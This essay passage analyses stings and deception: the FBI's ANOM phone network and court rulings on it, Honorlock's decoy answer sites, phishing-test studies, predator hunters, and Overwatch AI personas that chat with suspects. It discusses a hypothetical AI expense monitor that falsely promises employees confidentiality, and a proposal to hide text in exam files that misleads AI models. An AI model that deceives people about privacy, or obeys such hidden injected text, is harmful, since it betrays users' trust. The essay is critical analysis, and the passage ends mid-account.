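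Hoppe's 2025 article adds that reports fell back to almost zero after the Constitutional Court intervened. A rise when testing starts and a fall when it stops would be more convincing than the rise alone, especially since officials would not have forgotten their training so quickly. But Hoppe gives no monthly figures for the fall, and officials may have taken the ruling as a sign that the government had lost interest in bribery.

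Reporting can also grow for other reasons. Moldovan police officers reported 86 attempted bribes in 2022 and 494 in 2025 (Moldpres, *Around 500 attempts to bribe reported by police officers*, 2026). Interior ministry staff made 469 reports in the first half of 2026, up from 292 a year earlier (Rudenco, *Moldova’s Interior Ministry Reports 469 Bribery Attempts in 2026*, 2026). Integrity testing had been legal for years by 2022, so its introduction cannot explain the nearly sixfold increase that followed. More frequent tests, more bribery or easier reporting might each explain some of it.

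Corrupt officials may also adapt to tests without becoming honest. U4 describes Moldovan police officers who tried to cover the cameras in their patrol cars before taking bribes. In Hungary, some traffic police began demanding more bribes from foreign drivers, who were less likely to be undercover officers.

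## ANOM: phones sold with a false promise of privacy

The FBI secretly controlled ANOM, an encrypted phone network. Unlike officials who fail an integrity test, ANOM's users planned their own crimes. The FBI supplied their phones and misled them into believing that nobody else could read their messages. In 2025, three courts in Germany and Australia rejected attempts to keep those messages out of criminal trials.

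### How the network worked

ANOM grew out of an investigation into Phantom Secure, a company that sold encrypted phones to organised criminals. The FBI recruited the developer of a successor product by offering payment and the prospect of a lighter sentence. According to rulings by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, BGH (2025), and its Federal Constitutional Court, BVerfG (2025), the operation worked like this:

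1. The informant's distributors sold the phones, first in Australia and from summer 2019 worldwide. Sales depended on personal trust. In Europe, six months' use cost between €1,000 and €1,500, payable in a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin.
2. The messaging app was hidden behind the phone's calculator. Users could exchange texts, voice messages, photos and videos with other ANOM users, but could not make calls or browse the internet.
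3. Whenever someone sent a message, the app sent a hidden copy to a server in a European Union country. The FBI decrypted the copy there, encrypted it again, and moved it to a second server a few days later.
4. The EU country forwarded the data to the FBI every Monday, Wednesday and Friday until June 2021. The FBI shared messages with other police forces. German federal police could read those connected with Germany from September 2020, seven months before prosecutors formally asked for them.

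At its height, ANOM had more than 11,000 users, 1,650 of them in Australia, according to iTnews' *High Court upholds retrospective legal fix for AN0M surveillance sting*. Balani (2026), in *AN0M in the High Court*, counts 921 devices in Australia. Both report about 28 million messages in total. Balani reports almost 1,000 arrests and 400 people charged, while iTnews reports just over 390 arrests. Balani's arrest figure probably includes other countries.

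### Why the server was in a third country

The FBI refused to tell German prosecutors which country had the server, because it had promised that country confidentiality. But the US Department of Justice did explain why it considered the operation lawful. It said the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, did not apply because the FBI had not monitored US citizens or residents. It also said the FBI did not need a judge's order under the Wiretap Act because it had not used telecommunications infrastructure on American soil. The EU country did not pass on messages that people had sent or received in the United States.

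A convicted user told Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) that the only reason he could see for this arrangement was to avoid American safeguards. The judges replied that if those safeguards covered only American infrastructure, they did not apply to what the FBI had done, so the FBI had not broken them. That may be legally correct, but it lets an agency choose which safeguards apply by choosing where to put a server. In this case, Americans kept a protection that the FBI did not give to anyone else.

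### What the German courts decided

In January 2025 the BGH ruled that prosecutors could use ANOM messages against a drug dealer whom a court in Tübingen had convicted of 35 offences. Nine of the convictions rested on those messages. The BGH sent part of the sentence back to the lower court for other reasons, including Germany's new cannabis law.

German courts do not normally check whether foreign authorities obeyed their own law. They presume that those authorities acted lawfully unless there are solid signs that they did not, but they exclude evidence obtained in breach of basic standards, for example by torture. The judges applied this principle of "mutual trust" even though they did not know which country had the server or exactly what its court had authorised. In *Verwertbarkeit von Anom-Daten*, a note on the case, the German law professor Safferling (2025) asked whether checking would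 have been better than trust.

The judges also denied that the FBI had spied on people indiscriminately. They agreed with the federal prosecutor that buying the phone was itself grounds for suspicion, because it was expensive and sold only in criminal circles. They thought it unlikely that anyone would pay so much in cryptocurrency only to commit petty offences or keep lawful conversations private. In another decision that month, the BGH added that the phones had an emergency code that wiped all their data, for instance if the police seized them.

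The dealer's lawyers objected that the FBI had deceived the buyers. The judges answered that someone who obtains a tool believing it is especially suitable for crime does not deserve to have that trust protected. They called the copying of messages a permissible ruse. They also rejected the idea of entrapment, because nothing suggested that the FBI's middlemen had been in contact with the dealer's group. The dealer had already committed 25 similar offences using another encrypted service, Sky ECC, and had carried on.

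The case before the Constitutional Court concerned a man whom a Mannheim court had convicted of six drug offences, almost entirely on the basis of ANOM messages. In September 2025 three judges declined to take up his complaint, finding it inadmissible because he had not shown that the courts might have violated his rights. They still considered his arguments and saw no constitutional objection to the evidence. In their view he had a fair chance to defend himself, since he could have disputed the messages' authenticity but chose not to. They added that they had no information so far that would generally bar ANOM evidence, so a later challenge based on new facts remains possible.

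### What the High Court of Australia decided

The Australian case, *CD v The Commonwealth of Australia* (High Court of Australia, 2025), was about interception law. The defendants, CD and TB, faced charges of firearms offences and taking part in a criminal organisation. The federal police had obtained 11 warrants for surveillance devices, computer access and searches, but none under the act that prohibits intercepting messages as they pass over a telecommunications system. If ANOM had intercepted messages in this sense, the prosecution could not have used them. Two South Australian courts held that ANOM had not intercepted them.

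In November 2024 the High Court agreed to hear an appeal. A fortnight later the government introduced a bill under which messages obtained with those warrants would count as never having been intercepted. Parliament passed it before the end of the month.

In October 2025 the High Court of Australia unanimously upheld this retrospective law. The judges held that Parliament had not taken over the work of the courts, because the law changed only the rules of evidence and a court would still decide whether CD and TB were guilty. This ruling made the appeal pointless, so the High Court withdrew permission to appeal. It therefore never decided whether ANOM had intercepted messages, and nobody had asked it whether the sting was fair.

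Balani objects that the judges looked at the form of the law more than its practical effect. The messages are so incriminating that admitting them may largely settle whether someone is guilty. The judges relied partly on *Nicholas v The Queen* (1998), in which the High Court upheld a similar law for drug stings. That law required courts to disregard the fact that officers had committed an offence by importing the drugs. Davis (2025) argues in *The High Court of Australia Paves the Way* that the 2025 ruling also validates the global "outsourcing" of surveillance.

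### Whether buying the phone is enough for suspicion

Wahl (2026) reports in *What Remains of the ordre public in Transnational Surveillance?* that most German legal scholars disagree with the courts about suspicion. German law lets police monitor someone's communications only if specific facts connect a particular person with a serious offence. Wahl argues that the judges attached suspicion to an object rather than a person. By the same reasoning, he says, the police could suspect anyone with a numbered account in the Cayman Islands of money laundering.

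The comparison is a little unfair, because the judges relied on more than one unusual purchase. An ANOM buyer needed the right contacts, paid in cryptocurrency, and got an expensive phone that could not make a call. Together, these facts are much better evidence than the price alone, since a journalist or a company director might also pay for secure communication. They resemble the Canadian police's grounds for suspecting a narrow part of a website. The earlier investigation of Phantom Secure also gave the FBI some reason to expect mostly criminal customers.

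But most of what the courts knew about the buyers came from the FBI, which had designed the sales channel and refused to send witnesses or authenticate documents for German trials. After analysing the messages with a Europol team, the FBI also reported that people had used the phones exclusively for crime. Even if that is true, nobody knew it when the surveillance began.

Wahl also thinks splitting the operation between countries left defendants with nowhere to challenge it as a whole. German judges would not review what the FBI or the country hosting the server had done, and defendants could not go to court in a country they could not identify. The Constitutional Court answered that defendants could dispute the messages' authenticity, but this is of limited use if they cannot examine how investigators collected and selected the data.

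### Reports that a Lithuanian judge was misled

On 29 September 2025, six days after the Constitutional Court's decision and two days before its publication, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* identified the third country as Lithuania. The newspaper said it had seen the secret court order and emails between the FBI and Lithuanian police. *Vertrauen statt Rechtsstaat* (Althaus and Samek, 2025) summarises the newspaper's findings. The FBI had asked the Lithuanian police to rent servers. In October 2019 a judge in Vilnius then allowed the police to copy data from a server, without knowing that the police were running it themselves for the FBI.

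According to the newspaper, investigators and prosecutors had deliberately left three facts out of the request:

- The FBI had developed the phone service itself.
- The server held messages that the FBI had already decrypted.
- The police wanted to monitor communications continuously, not copy the data once.

Remigijus Merkevičius, a Lithuanian professor of criminal law, told the newspaper that the judge would not have approved the request if she had known the facts.

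Althaus and Samek, both practising lawyers, say that a court would still have to confirm this. They doubt that defendants could prove it themselves, because the journalist may refuse to reveal his sources and German courts often reject requests to question witnesses abroad. They want prosecutors to obtain the Lithuanian files and question the judge.

If the newspaper is right, the authorities deceived a judge, and the German courts mistakenly presumed that the authorities had behaved lawfully. The deception would also cast doubt on one of the safeguards in Cavca's case, a judge's review of the plan, because that review can't protect anyone if the judge doesn't know what the police are going to do.

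### Why entrapment tests barely apply

A false assurance of privacy removes a deterrent to crime but does not supply a motive. The FBI did not ask ANOM users to sell drugs, offer them money, or give them a target to rob. By Hill and colleagues' definition, the FBI did not entrap them, because it did not solicit or encourage any of their crimes. A Canadian court would probably not treat selling a phone as offering an opportunity to commit a particular crime. Both American tests mainly concern pressure or temptation. The Postal Service's promise to Jacobson about unopened mail was different because it came with an offer of illegal goods.

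The distributors have a better argument than the users that the government created their crime, because they were selling the FBI's own product. American prosecutors charged 17 people with working for ANOM, and the BVerfG noted prosecutions of people who had helped develop or market it believing it was genuine.

Removing a deterrent can still change what someone does. In a simple model, a person commits an offence if the gain *G* is greater than *qL*, where *q* is how likely they think they are to be caught and *L* is what they would lose. Suppose an employee could gain €200 by claiming for an invented trip, but would lose a job worth €20,000 to them if the company found out. If they put the risk at 2 percent, the expected loss is €400, so they don't make the claim. If the expense monitor persuades them that the risk is only 0.5 percent, the expected loss falls to €100, so they make it. With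 the risk still at 2 percent, a bonus of slightly more than €200 would have the same effect, and many courts would call that bonus an inducement.

The model leaves out people who would not cheat whatever the payoff. But it shows that the difference between adding a motive and removing a deterrent matters less than the entrapment tests suggest. What the person would have believed without the false promise matters more. Most ANOM buyers could probably have bought another phone they trusted just as much, as the Tübingen dealer had done. For them, the FBI's promise barely changed *q*.

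### The case for deceiving people about privacy

The main argument for the ANOM operation is that it produced unusually good evidence. Users chose the crime, the partners and the quantities, and described them in their own words without an undercover officer steering the conversation. A promise of privacy is also less likely than an integrity test to catch people who would otherwise have stayed honest, provided that ANOM's users would have behaved the same way on another supposedly secure phone.

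Criminals also have little claim to a reliable tool for their crimes. Police already deceive suspects in other ways. The BGH pointed out that German law allows undercover officers and even lets investigators use fabricated child-abuse images, which criminal groups may demand as proof that a newcomer is not from the police. By comparison, selling someone a phone that leaks their messages seems fairly mild. If the sting also makes drug dealers distrust the next seller of encrypted phones, most people would count that as a benefit.

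### The case against

People who believe a false promise of privacy talk about their illnesses, affairs, debts and opinions of their boss, as well as any crimes. The promise encourages them to reveal things they would otherwise have kept to themselves, whereas a hidden camera only records what they happen to do in front of it. The BGH held that the messages in its case concerned only crimes and did not touch the most private parts of life. It is hard to believe this was true of all 28 million messages, even if nearly every user was a criminal.

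A false promise of privacy also takes away people's main way of protecting themselves. Someone who suspects a hidden camera can stop talking or ask whether there is one, but asking doesn't protect them if the answer is a lie. The more carefully they ask, the more directly the other side has to lie. Deceiving them this way wrongs them even if they have nothing to hide.

Finally, false promises of privacy make honest ones harder to believe. A sting that leads to prosecutions will usually become public, because prosecutors have to explain where their evidence came from. After that, an honest provider of private communication must convince customers that it is not another ANOM. Publishing its code or paying for an outside audit may help, but both cost money, and many users cannot judge the results. The police get the evidence, but other organisations pay much of this cost.

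That objection is weak when the promise comes from a stranger selling phones to drug traffickers, since few people benefit from being able to trust such promises. It is much stronger when the promise comes from an employer, a hospital or a well-known software company.

### The American doctrine of misplaced trust

American law gives little protection to people who confide in the wrong person. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), Edward Partin, a union official, spent time with the union leader Jimmy Hoffa during Hoffa's trial and told federal agents that Hoffa was trying to bribe jurors. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect a wrongdoer's mistaken belief that a confidant will keep a secret. In *United States v. White* (1971), an informer wore a hidden radio transmitter while government agents listened in. The Court allowed the evidence, and four justices saw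 no constitutional difference between an informer who reports a conversation afterwards and one who transmits it live.

The doctrine fits ANOM poorly. Partin and the informer in White's case took part in the conversations they reported. An ANOM user typically wrote to an accomplice who kept the secret, and the leak came from the phone, which makes ANOM closer to a wiretap. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that FBI agents needed a judge's authorisation to record a man's calls from a public phone booth. Prosecutors could reply that ANOM users sent copies of their messages to the company, but the users did not know about the copies, so they were hardly confiding in it.

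The confidential chat with the expense monitor fits the doctrine better, because the employee is talking directly to the system that informs on them. If the police ran the monitor, an American court might treat it much like Partin. But the doctrine covers only whether listening is an unconstitutional search, not whether the lie is fair or what an employer should be allowed to do.

One AI overseer could also be the informer in thousands of conversations at once. The justices assumed that everyone takes a risk when they confide in someone, and that risk was tolerable partly because the police could recruit only so many informers. Justice Harlan, who dissented in White's case, feared that people would speak less freely if anyone they talked to might be transmitting to the government.

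### Promising privacy to the general public

The German courts' reasons for accepting ANOM depend heavily on who bought it. If one in ten of its 11,000 users had a lawful reason for wanting secrecy, the police would have read the private messages of 1,100 innocent people. If the police instead offered everyone a free "private" messaging app, and one in a hundred of its million users used it for serious crime, the police would read the messages of 990,000 innocent people.

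Installing an app is not grounds for suspicion when the app is free and not distributed through criminal channels. Its users have not obtained a tool for crime, so the argument that their trust deserves no protection fails. The operation would also intrude far more on users' lives, because they would use the app for everyday things. Even by the BGH's reasoning, it would look like indiscriminate surveillance, which the court said ANOM was not.

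The promise is also more likely to change what ordinary people do than what traffickers do. An experienced trafficker already uses encrypted phones and takes precautions, whereas an employee who has never cheated may only start to consider it once a trusted system says nobody checks. A chatbot that promises confidentiality to a company's whole workforce, or one whose maker promises its users privacy, is therefore much more like the free app than like ANOM. The case for deception is stronger if the company already has evidence against a small group of employees and makes the false promise only to them.

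People with nothing criminal to hide may lose the most if promises of privacy become unreliable. For example, a nurse addicted to painkillers might use a confidential helpline to ask for treatment. If hospitals were known to run stings through similar services, the nurse might not call, and the hospital would lose a chance to prevent the thefts it was trying to detect.

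## Decoy answer sites and fake phishing emails: tests run by schools and employers

Honorlock, an American company, sells software that watches students while they take exams at home. It also set up decoy websites. Like the FBI's ANOM phones, these looked useful to people breaking the rules but secretly recorded whoever used them. Honorlock's customers are mostly universities rather than police forces, so entrapment law hardly applies to it.

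### How Honorlock's decoy sites worked

During an exam, Honorlock's AI software monitors the student's webcam and microphone and alerts a human proctor if it detects a possible problem. But a student can look up answers on a phone outside the camera's view, and the company created its decoy sites to catch this. Honorlock (2020) called them "honeypot" sites in a data-protection notice.

Kurt Wilson, a computer science student in Florida, found about a dozen of the decoy sites by searching for code and questions they had in common. Five were still running in 2022, when reporters examined them for The Markup's *A Network of Fake Test Answer Sites Is Trying to Incriminate Students*. The sites listed thousands of exam questions, each with a "show answer" button. Clicking it played a chime but gave no answer. The page also sent Honorlock's server details of the visitor's device, mouse movements,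 clicks and typing.

Honorlock's patent explains how the company could link a visitor to an exam. The State Press' *From detecting phones to using decoy sites* (2022), an article in Arizona State University's student newspaper, describes the steps:

1. A professor sends Honorlock the exam questions, and the company "watermarks" them by replacing some letters with substitute characters.
2. Honorlock publishes the watermarked questions on a decoy site. If a student pastes one into a search engine, the substitute characters push the decoy site up the results.
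3. The professor can also supply a few questions that appear nowhere else online. Honorlock leaves these unmarked, so that a student who retypes one is also likely to find the decoy.
4. When the page loads, a hidden web beacon reports the time and the visitor's IP address, a number that identifies a device or network.
5. Honorlock compares this information with what it has collected from the exam computer, and reports any match to the professor.

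The chime is a further check, because the exam computer's microphone may pick it up if the phone is in the same room.

An IP address alone would be weak evidence, because two flatmates taking the same course might share an internet connection, and one might look up a practice question while the other sits the exam. The chime is better evidence because it places the phone near the student. The professor decides what to do with the report, and Arizona State can punish cheating with anything from a lower grade to expulsion.

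Passive monitoring also makes mistakes, which is the best argument for decoys. Daniel Marburger, an economist at Arizona State, told The State Press that around 99 percent of the flags from Respondus, a competing product, were errors. Staring at the ceiling can look like cheating on camera, but few students would have an innocent reason to look up an exam question during the exam.

### The charge of entrapment

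Sarah Eaton, who studies academic integrity at the University of Calgary, described the practice to The Markup as "entrapment." Ceceilia Parnther of St. John's University compared it to a teacher putting the answer key on the corner of each desk and then penalising students for looking.

Parnther's comparison is unfair to Honorlock in one respect. Every student in that classroom would see the answer key, but a student reaches the decoy site only by searching for an exam question. A closer comparison would be a false answer key in a cupboard that students are forbidden to open.

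Under Hill and colleagues' definition, the sites are decoys and probably not entrapment. The "show answer" button goes a little further than a wallet left on the pavement because it offers something. But a student who sees the button has already broken the rule against searching, and nobody at Honorlock suggested the search. Under the American tests, the site would be a mere opportunity. Canadian police would need evidence that students were cheating in this way, but a page people find by pasting in an exam question is about as narrow an online space as police could define.

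The sites are easier to criticise for recording anyone who visited, including people who were not taking an exam and only wanted to know the shape of a formaldehyde molecule. The sites did not mention Honorlock by name, so these visitors had little chance of finding out who was collecting their data.

Honorlock also offers a feature called "Search and Destroy", which finds leaked exam questions on other websites and sends the owners removal requests. Removing real answers protects the exam without deceiving anyone. But if a professor also uses the decoys, a student who searches is more likely to find only the decoy. David Boyles, who teaches writing at Arizona State, thought professors should set exams that students cannot pass by using Google.

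Arizona State suggested that professors warn students about an "integrity algorithm" and tell them not to search for answers, even on a second device. This warning gives students fair notice of the rule and some notice of enforcement, but it does not mention false websites. Moldova's law on integrity tests required more disclosure, since employers had to tell officials that staged tests could happen. A university could announce that it uses decoy sites without naming them.

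### Whether the sites still run

Honorlock still says that it operates such sites. Its *Exam Taker Privacy Notice* (2022), which was on the company's website in May 2026, calls them "seed sites" and says that the company designed them to appear in searches for exam content and may record a visitor's IP address, device and how they reached the site. The notice doesn't name the sites, so it does not show whether they still include the five that The Markup examined. Universities continue to use the company's software. North Dakota State University's *What to Know About Honorlock Proctoring This Fall* (2026), for example, gave staff instructions for the autumn term.

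Honorlock's *Test Taker Privacy Statement*, online in July 2026, is less informative. It says the company does not scan phones on a student's network, and refers only to a "patented process" for detecting searches. The scanning claim can be true because the phone itself contacts the decoy site. But a student who read only this statement would not learn that Honorlock owns some answer sites.

Students can now ask a chatbot for the answer, which makes decoy websites less useful. *DoPE* (2026) proposes putting the decoy in the exam file itself, using differences between what a person sees in the file and what an AI model extracts from it. The hidden text can stop the model from solving the question or lead it to an answer that shows the student relied on AI. Students who read the questions themselves should never notice the decoy, although a blind student's screen reader might read it aloud.

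Instructors can plant answers without a software company. The Markup describes a mathematics teaching assistant at Princeton who posted a wrong solution online that cited an irrelevant theorem. Several students were accused of cheating because of their answers to the question. This method doesn't require anyone to match devices, because the evidence is in the student's own work. It is also more deceptive than Honorlock's button, because the teaching assistant deliberately taught the wrong answer to anyone who found it.

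### Fake phishing emails

The most common decoy at work is the simulated phishing email, a harmless imitation of the emails that trick people into clicking malicious links or giving away passwords. Employers send these to staff and usually show a training page to anyone who clicks. The US health department recommends that medium and large healthcare organisations send them every month.

A phishing test mainly measures attention, because people who click on a false link usually think the email is genuine. Someone who keeps a duplicate refund, by contrast, knows the money belongs to the company. Clicking may break a security rule but is hardly evidence of dishonesty. Phishing tests are still useful for judging larger stings because employers send the same bait to thousands of people and log who takes it. Researchers have also studied phishing tests with control groups, which the police integrity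 tests in New York and New South Wales lacked.

The most informative trial was at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system in California. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of fake phishing emails that the hospital sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Those in the control group saw only an error page if they clicked. The other four groups saw either general advice or advice about the email they had just received, as a fixed page or an interactive exercise. The hospital also varied the order of the emails so that the researchers could separate the effect of training from the effect of each email's difficulty.

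On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than a quarter. People who completed interactive training were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

The wording of the email mattered far more:

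| Subject of the false email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% |
| Problem with a login account | 1.9% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 7.6% |
| Shared medical document | 9.2% |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Holiday policy | 30.8% |

The gap between the least and most effective emails was 29 points, about 17 times the average effect of training. A manager who compared one department's result on the password email with another's on the holiday email would wrongly attribute the effect of the emails to the employees. An AI overseer that wrote a different message for each employee would have this problem with all of its results. It could avoid the problem by choosing at random from a fixed set of messages, as the hospital did.

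Most employees also failed eventually. In the first month 9.7 percent clicked, but by the eighth month 56 percent had clicked at least once. The average failure rate was nearly 13 percent per email, so if everyone had been equally likely to click each time, about 65 percent would have failed at least once. The actual 56 percent is not much lower, which suggests that a small group of careless people did not cause most of the failures. Ho and colleagues also found that avoiding one email did not strongly predict whether someone would avoid the next.

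An integrity test could produce a different pattern, because dishonesty may be more consistent in some people than carelessness is in others. But an employer should check this before treating one failure as a sign of character. It could repeat the same kind of test several times to see whether the same people fail.

### Why training may not help

Daniele Lain's research group had already found worse results in a 15-month trial with 14,000 employees of a large company, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021). Half of the participants saw a voluntary training page after they failed a test, while the other half saw nothing. The group shown the page clicked more often in total, 3,593 times compared with 3,087, and more of its members clicked on two or more emails, 801 compared with 647.

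The hospital's result was slightly positive and the company's was negative, but neither supports the idea that failing a test teaches people much. One reason may be that even the most susceptible employees mostly knew how to recognise phishing but were not paying attention, as Lain, Jost and Matetic (2024) concluded in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*. Rewards did not make employees more careful. Ho and colleagues note that employees who received training in that study did no better than those warned only about the consequences of failing again. A short reminder may therefore account for most of the benefit.

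This is mildly encouraging for employers who want to deter expense fraud. If a reminder is enough, a company could tell its staff that it checks for duplicate refunds without sending fake ones to test them. The phishing studies do not test this directly, and a warning might affect a busy person quite differently from a determined cheat.

Unlike the targets of a sting against dishonest employees, the hospital's staff also knew that phishing tests took place, and the hospital had assured them that the results would not affect their jobs. Many mistakes are acceptable when nobody can lose a job over a test, but if the company with the expense monitor dismissed people for keeping the duplicate refund, it would need much better evidence about each person.

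### GoDaddy's false holiday bonus

In December 2020, GoDaddy, an American company that registers internet addresses, tested its employees with a fake phishing email. It promised a $650 holiday bonus and asked them to fill in a form with their details. About 500 people did so. Two days later, they learned that there was no bonus and that they would have to repeat their security training because they had failed the test.

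GoDaddy's fake phishing email caused an outcry after an Arizona news site reported it. The company sent it in the first winter of the coronavirus pandemic, after cutting or moving hundreds of jobs that year. GoDaddy apologised and admitted that the email was insensitive, but said it resembled real attacks.

GoDaddy was right that criminals would use such an email. A company that tested its employees only with dull messages about passwords would underestimate its risk, as the hospital's results show. But the bonus email hurt people in a way that a false parcel notice would not have, because it made employees believe their employer had decided to reward them. Some may have planned how to spend the money. The email also used GoDaddy's own name, so employees had reason to doubt the next genuine message about pay.

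An AI overseer told to find the test phishing emails that most people click on would learn that news about holidays works better than news about passwords, and it might learn that money works better still. With access to personnel files, it could promise a pay rise to someone who had just asked for one. To prevent this, an employer would have to rule out certain subjects in advance, such as pay, redundancy and illness, even if that made the tests less realistic.

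### The law on private tests

The GoDaddy employees could not have claimed entrapment, because they faced no criminal charge and neither a government official nor anyone working with one had tricked them. A student accused of cheating or an employee facing dismissal has to rely on other rules, such as employment contracts, university procedures and privacy law.

In much of the United States, these rules give employees little protection because most private employers may dismiss people for almost any reason. An unfair test may therefore be legal. Exceptions include discrimination law and union agreements. Labour law also restricts employers' spying on union activity and coercive questioning of workers about it, so a company would take a serious legal risk if its "confidential" chatbot asked who was organising a union.

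European employees have more protection, although it is far from absolute. The leading case on covert monitoring at work is *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. In 2009, monthly stock losses at a supermarket near Barcelona rose to almost €25,000. The company told staff about the visible cameras it installed at the entrances and exits, but not about the ones it hid above the checkouts. Within ten days, the hidden cameras recorded employees stealing goods and helping others to do so. The company dismissed 14 people, five of whom complained that it had breached their right to private life.

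A panel of judges agreed with the five in 2018, but the following year the Grand Chamber, which hears the European Court's most important cases, ruled against them 14 to 3. The judges considered whether the company had told its staff about the cameras, how far the cameras intruded, why the company needed them, whether milder measures would have worked, and how it used the recordings. The company should normally have told staff about all the cameras, but it had suffered serious losses, it had filmed for only ten days, and the checkouts were open to the public. The judges warned that the slightest suspicion of theft would not justify hidden cameras.

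The supermarket's cameras only recorded what happened, and nobody left money beside the till to see who would take it. In a sting, a judge would also have to consider that the employer had created the opportunity. The case therefore gives only limited support to the duplicate refund test. A company with heavy losses from false claims might defend a short test in the department responsible, but it could not show a comparable need if it sent refunds to its entire workforce out of curiosity.

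The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also requires organisations to handle personal data fairly and openly, and generally prevents them from leaving a decision as serious as dismissal to software alone. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, is mainly responsible. Honorlock tells exam takers in Europe and Britain that the controller is their school or other testing organisation. A university that buys the software therefore cannot leave all the legal questions about decoy sites to the company.

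The confidential chat would probably be hard to defend under these rules. Organisations must normally tell people who will receive their data, but the expense monitor sends employees' answers to the finance department after telling them that nobody will receive those answers. Because this lie is about how employees' data is used, data-protection law applies to the chat directly, unlike entrapment law.

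The EU's AI Act also classifies software that watches students for cheating or monitors workers' behaviour as high-risk. Its requirements for such systems include human oversight and record-keeping. These may make an overseer easier to inspect, but they do not settle whether an employer may bait workers.

### How private stings can damage prosecutions

A private organisation that intends to take its evidence to the police also has to consider what happens in court. American "predator hunters" often learn this too late. They pose as children online, arrange to meet the adults who respond, and film the confrontation for social media. Sottile (2026), in *'To Catch a Predator' spawned a generation of online pedophile hunters*, traces the practice to a television series that NBC cancelled in 2008 after one of the show's targets killed himself.

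These stings have spread well beyond television. Anchorage Daily News' *How vigilante predator catchers are infiltrating the criminal justice system* (2022) cites a Washington Post analysis that found at least 160 active groups over three years. A YouTube channel had counted more than 920 amateur stings by that September. Watford (2026), in *As ‘child predator hunters’ go viral, states grapple with the risks*, reports that some officials warn the groups' methods can jeopardise criminal investigations and public safety.

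The filmed confrontation warns the suspect, who may delete messages or destroy a phone before the police can get a search warrant. Volunteers may also fail to save the whole conversation, which lets a defence lawyer argue that the missing part would show who first suggested sex. Click2Houston's *Caught on camera but not charged* (2026) reports that Texas does not prohibit civilian stings, but that officials there asked the public to involve them from the start. One official said that a failed prosecution is worse than a delayed arrest.

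Many prosecutors will not accept the groups' cases. Petrof's *Predator hunting groups have little room in legal system* reports that local prosecutors in Pennsylvania oppose using civilian investigators, and NewsNation found similar refusals around the country. The groups do have some successes. One in Indiana told NewsNation that its stings had led to 150 arrests and 61 convictions. Some of the cases without a conviction may still have been open, and the figures do not show how many people the group confronted who were never arrested.

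If the police work closely with a group of amateur hunters, they may strengthen the evidence but also give the defendant an entrapment claim, because a court could treat the hunters as government agents, as the U.S. Supreme Court treated the informer Kalchinian in Sherman's case. If the hunters act alone, the defendant usually cannot use that defence, even if they badgered him for weeks. American law can therefore protect people less from amateurs than from trained officers.

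The same gap would affect a company that ran its expense monitor without police involvement and then gave the results to prosecutors. An employee whom the monitor had pestered into padding a claim might have no entrapment defence, although a prosecutor could decline the case. The company could reduce the risk of a failed prosecution by contacting the police before testing anyone and by keeping every message, including those sent to employees who refused.

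An AI monitor would also need to know something about the people it tested. KGOU (2025) describes a sting by Oklahoma Predator Prevention, after which prosecutors charged a man with three offences. The case was dismissed almost four months later, which the group attributed to his mental disability. One volunteer called that a "technicality", but a disability can affect whether someone understood what he was doing and whether he can fairly stand trial. A monitor that communicates only by text might miss signs of a disability that would be obvious to anyone who met the employee.

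## Overwatch: AI personas that talk to suspects for the police

Massive Blue, a New York company, sells American police departments software called Overwatch, which operates "personas", fictional people who chat with suspects on social media and by text. The software can write the messages itself, whereas an officer had to write every message when York Regional Police posed as teenagers online.

### What Massive Blue sells

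Most of what the public knows about Overwatch comes from documents that reporters obtained under public records laws. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, which appeared in April 2025 with support from Wired, quotes the company's promise of "lifelike virtual agents" that "infiltrate and engage criminal networks". The software scans social media for signs of crime. Its personas, which have their own accounts and AI-generated profile pictures, then chat with suspects to gather intelligence, according to Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* (2025). The personas in the company's marketing include:

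- "Jason", a shy, bilingual 14-year-old whose parents came from Ecuador, meant for child trafficking cases;
- "Heidi", a lonely, divorced activist of 36 who was born in San Francisco;
- a 25-year-old from Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents came from Yemen and who speaks a Yemeni dialect of Arabic;
- pimps, escorts, money launderers, a "college protestor" and an "external recruiter for protests".

Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract for round-the-clock monitoring and up to 50 personas across three categories of investigation, according to Liberty Nation, which cites Wired. The state's Department of Public Safety paid for it with a grant for preventing human trafficking. Emanuel Maiberg, one of the 404 Media reporters, told Malwarebytes that the personas may be easier to sell for trafficking cases than for gun crime because few people know where trafficking happens or who commits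 it.

Overwatch had led to no known arrests by the summer of 2024, according to 404 Media, and Malwarebytes still knew of none in May 2025. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* reports that the Pinal County sheriff had made no arrests after six months, although his office was following a lead about arson. The lack of arrests might mean that the personas don't work, that police use them only for background intelligence, or that investigations were unfinished. In August 2026, *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues*, a WBUR broadcast about free speech, described the company as offering personas to departments across the country.

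Attending a protest is legal, so using these personas on protesters raises a free speech issue. Police who send "Jason" to talk to a suspected trafficker are at least looking for a crime, but police who send a "college protestor" into a student group may only be collecting political opinions. Students may speak less openly once they learn that such personas exist. An "external recruiter" could also help create the protest it reports on.

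Entrapment law would not help these students unless prosecutors charged them with a crime. 404 Media points out that the Trump administration had revoked the visas of hundreds of students, many of whom had protested against Israel's war in Gaza. Information from a persona could contribute to a decision to revoke a visa without a criminal court examining how the persona obtained it.

### Officers who use AI-made faces

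Other police forces use AI for the photographs and leave the conversation to an officer. In September 2026, an officer working with police in Livonia, Michigan, set up a profile for "Caleb" on Taimi, a dating app for LGBTQ people. The profile had an AI-generated picture of a teenage boy and gave no age. Cole (2026), in *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child*, describes what followed, based on the officer's affidavit:

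1. A man messaged "Caleb", and they moved to WhatsApp.
2. A few minutes later he asked how old Caleb was. The officer answered 15, and the man said he was interested.
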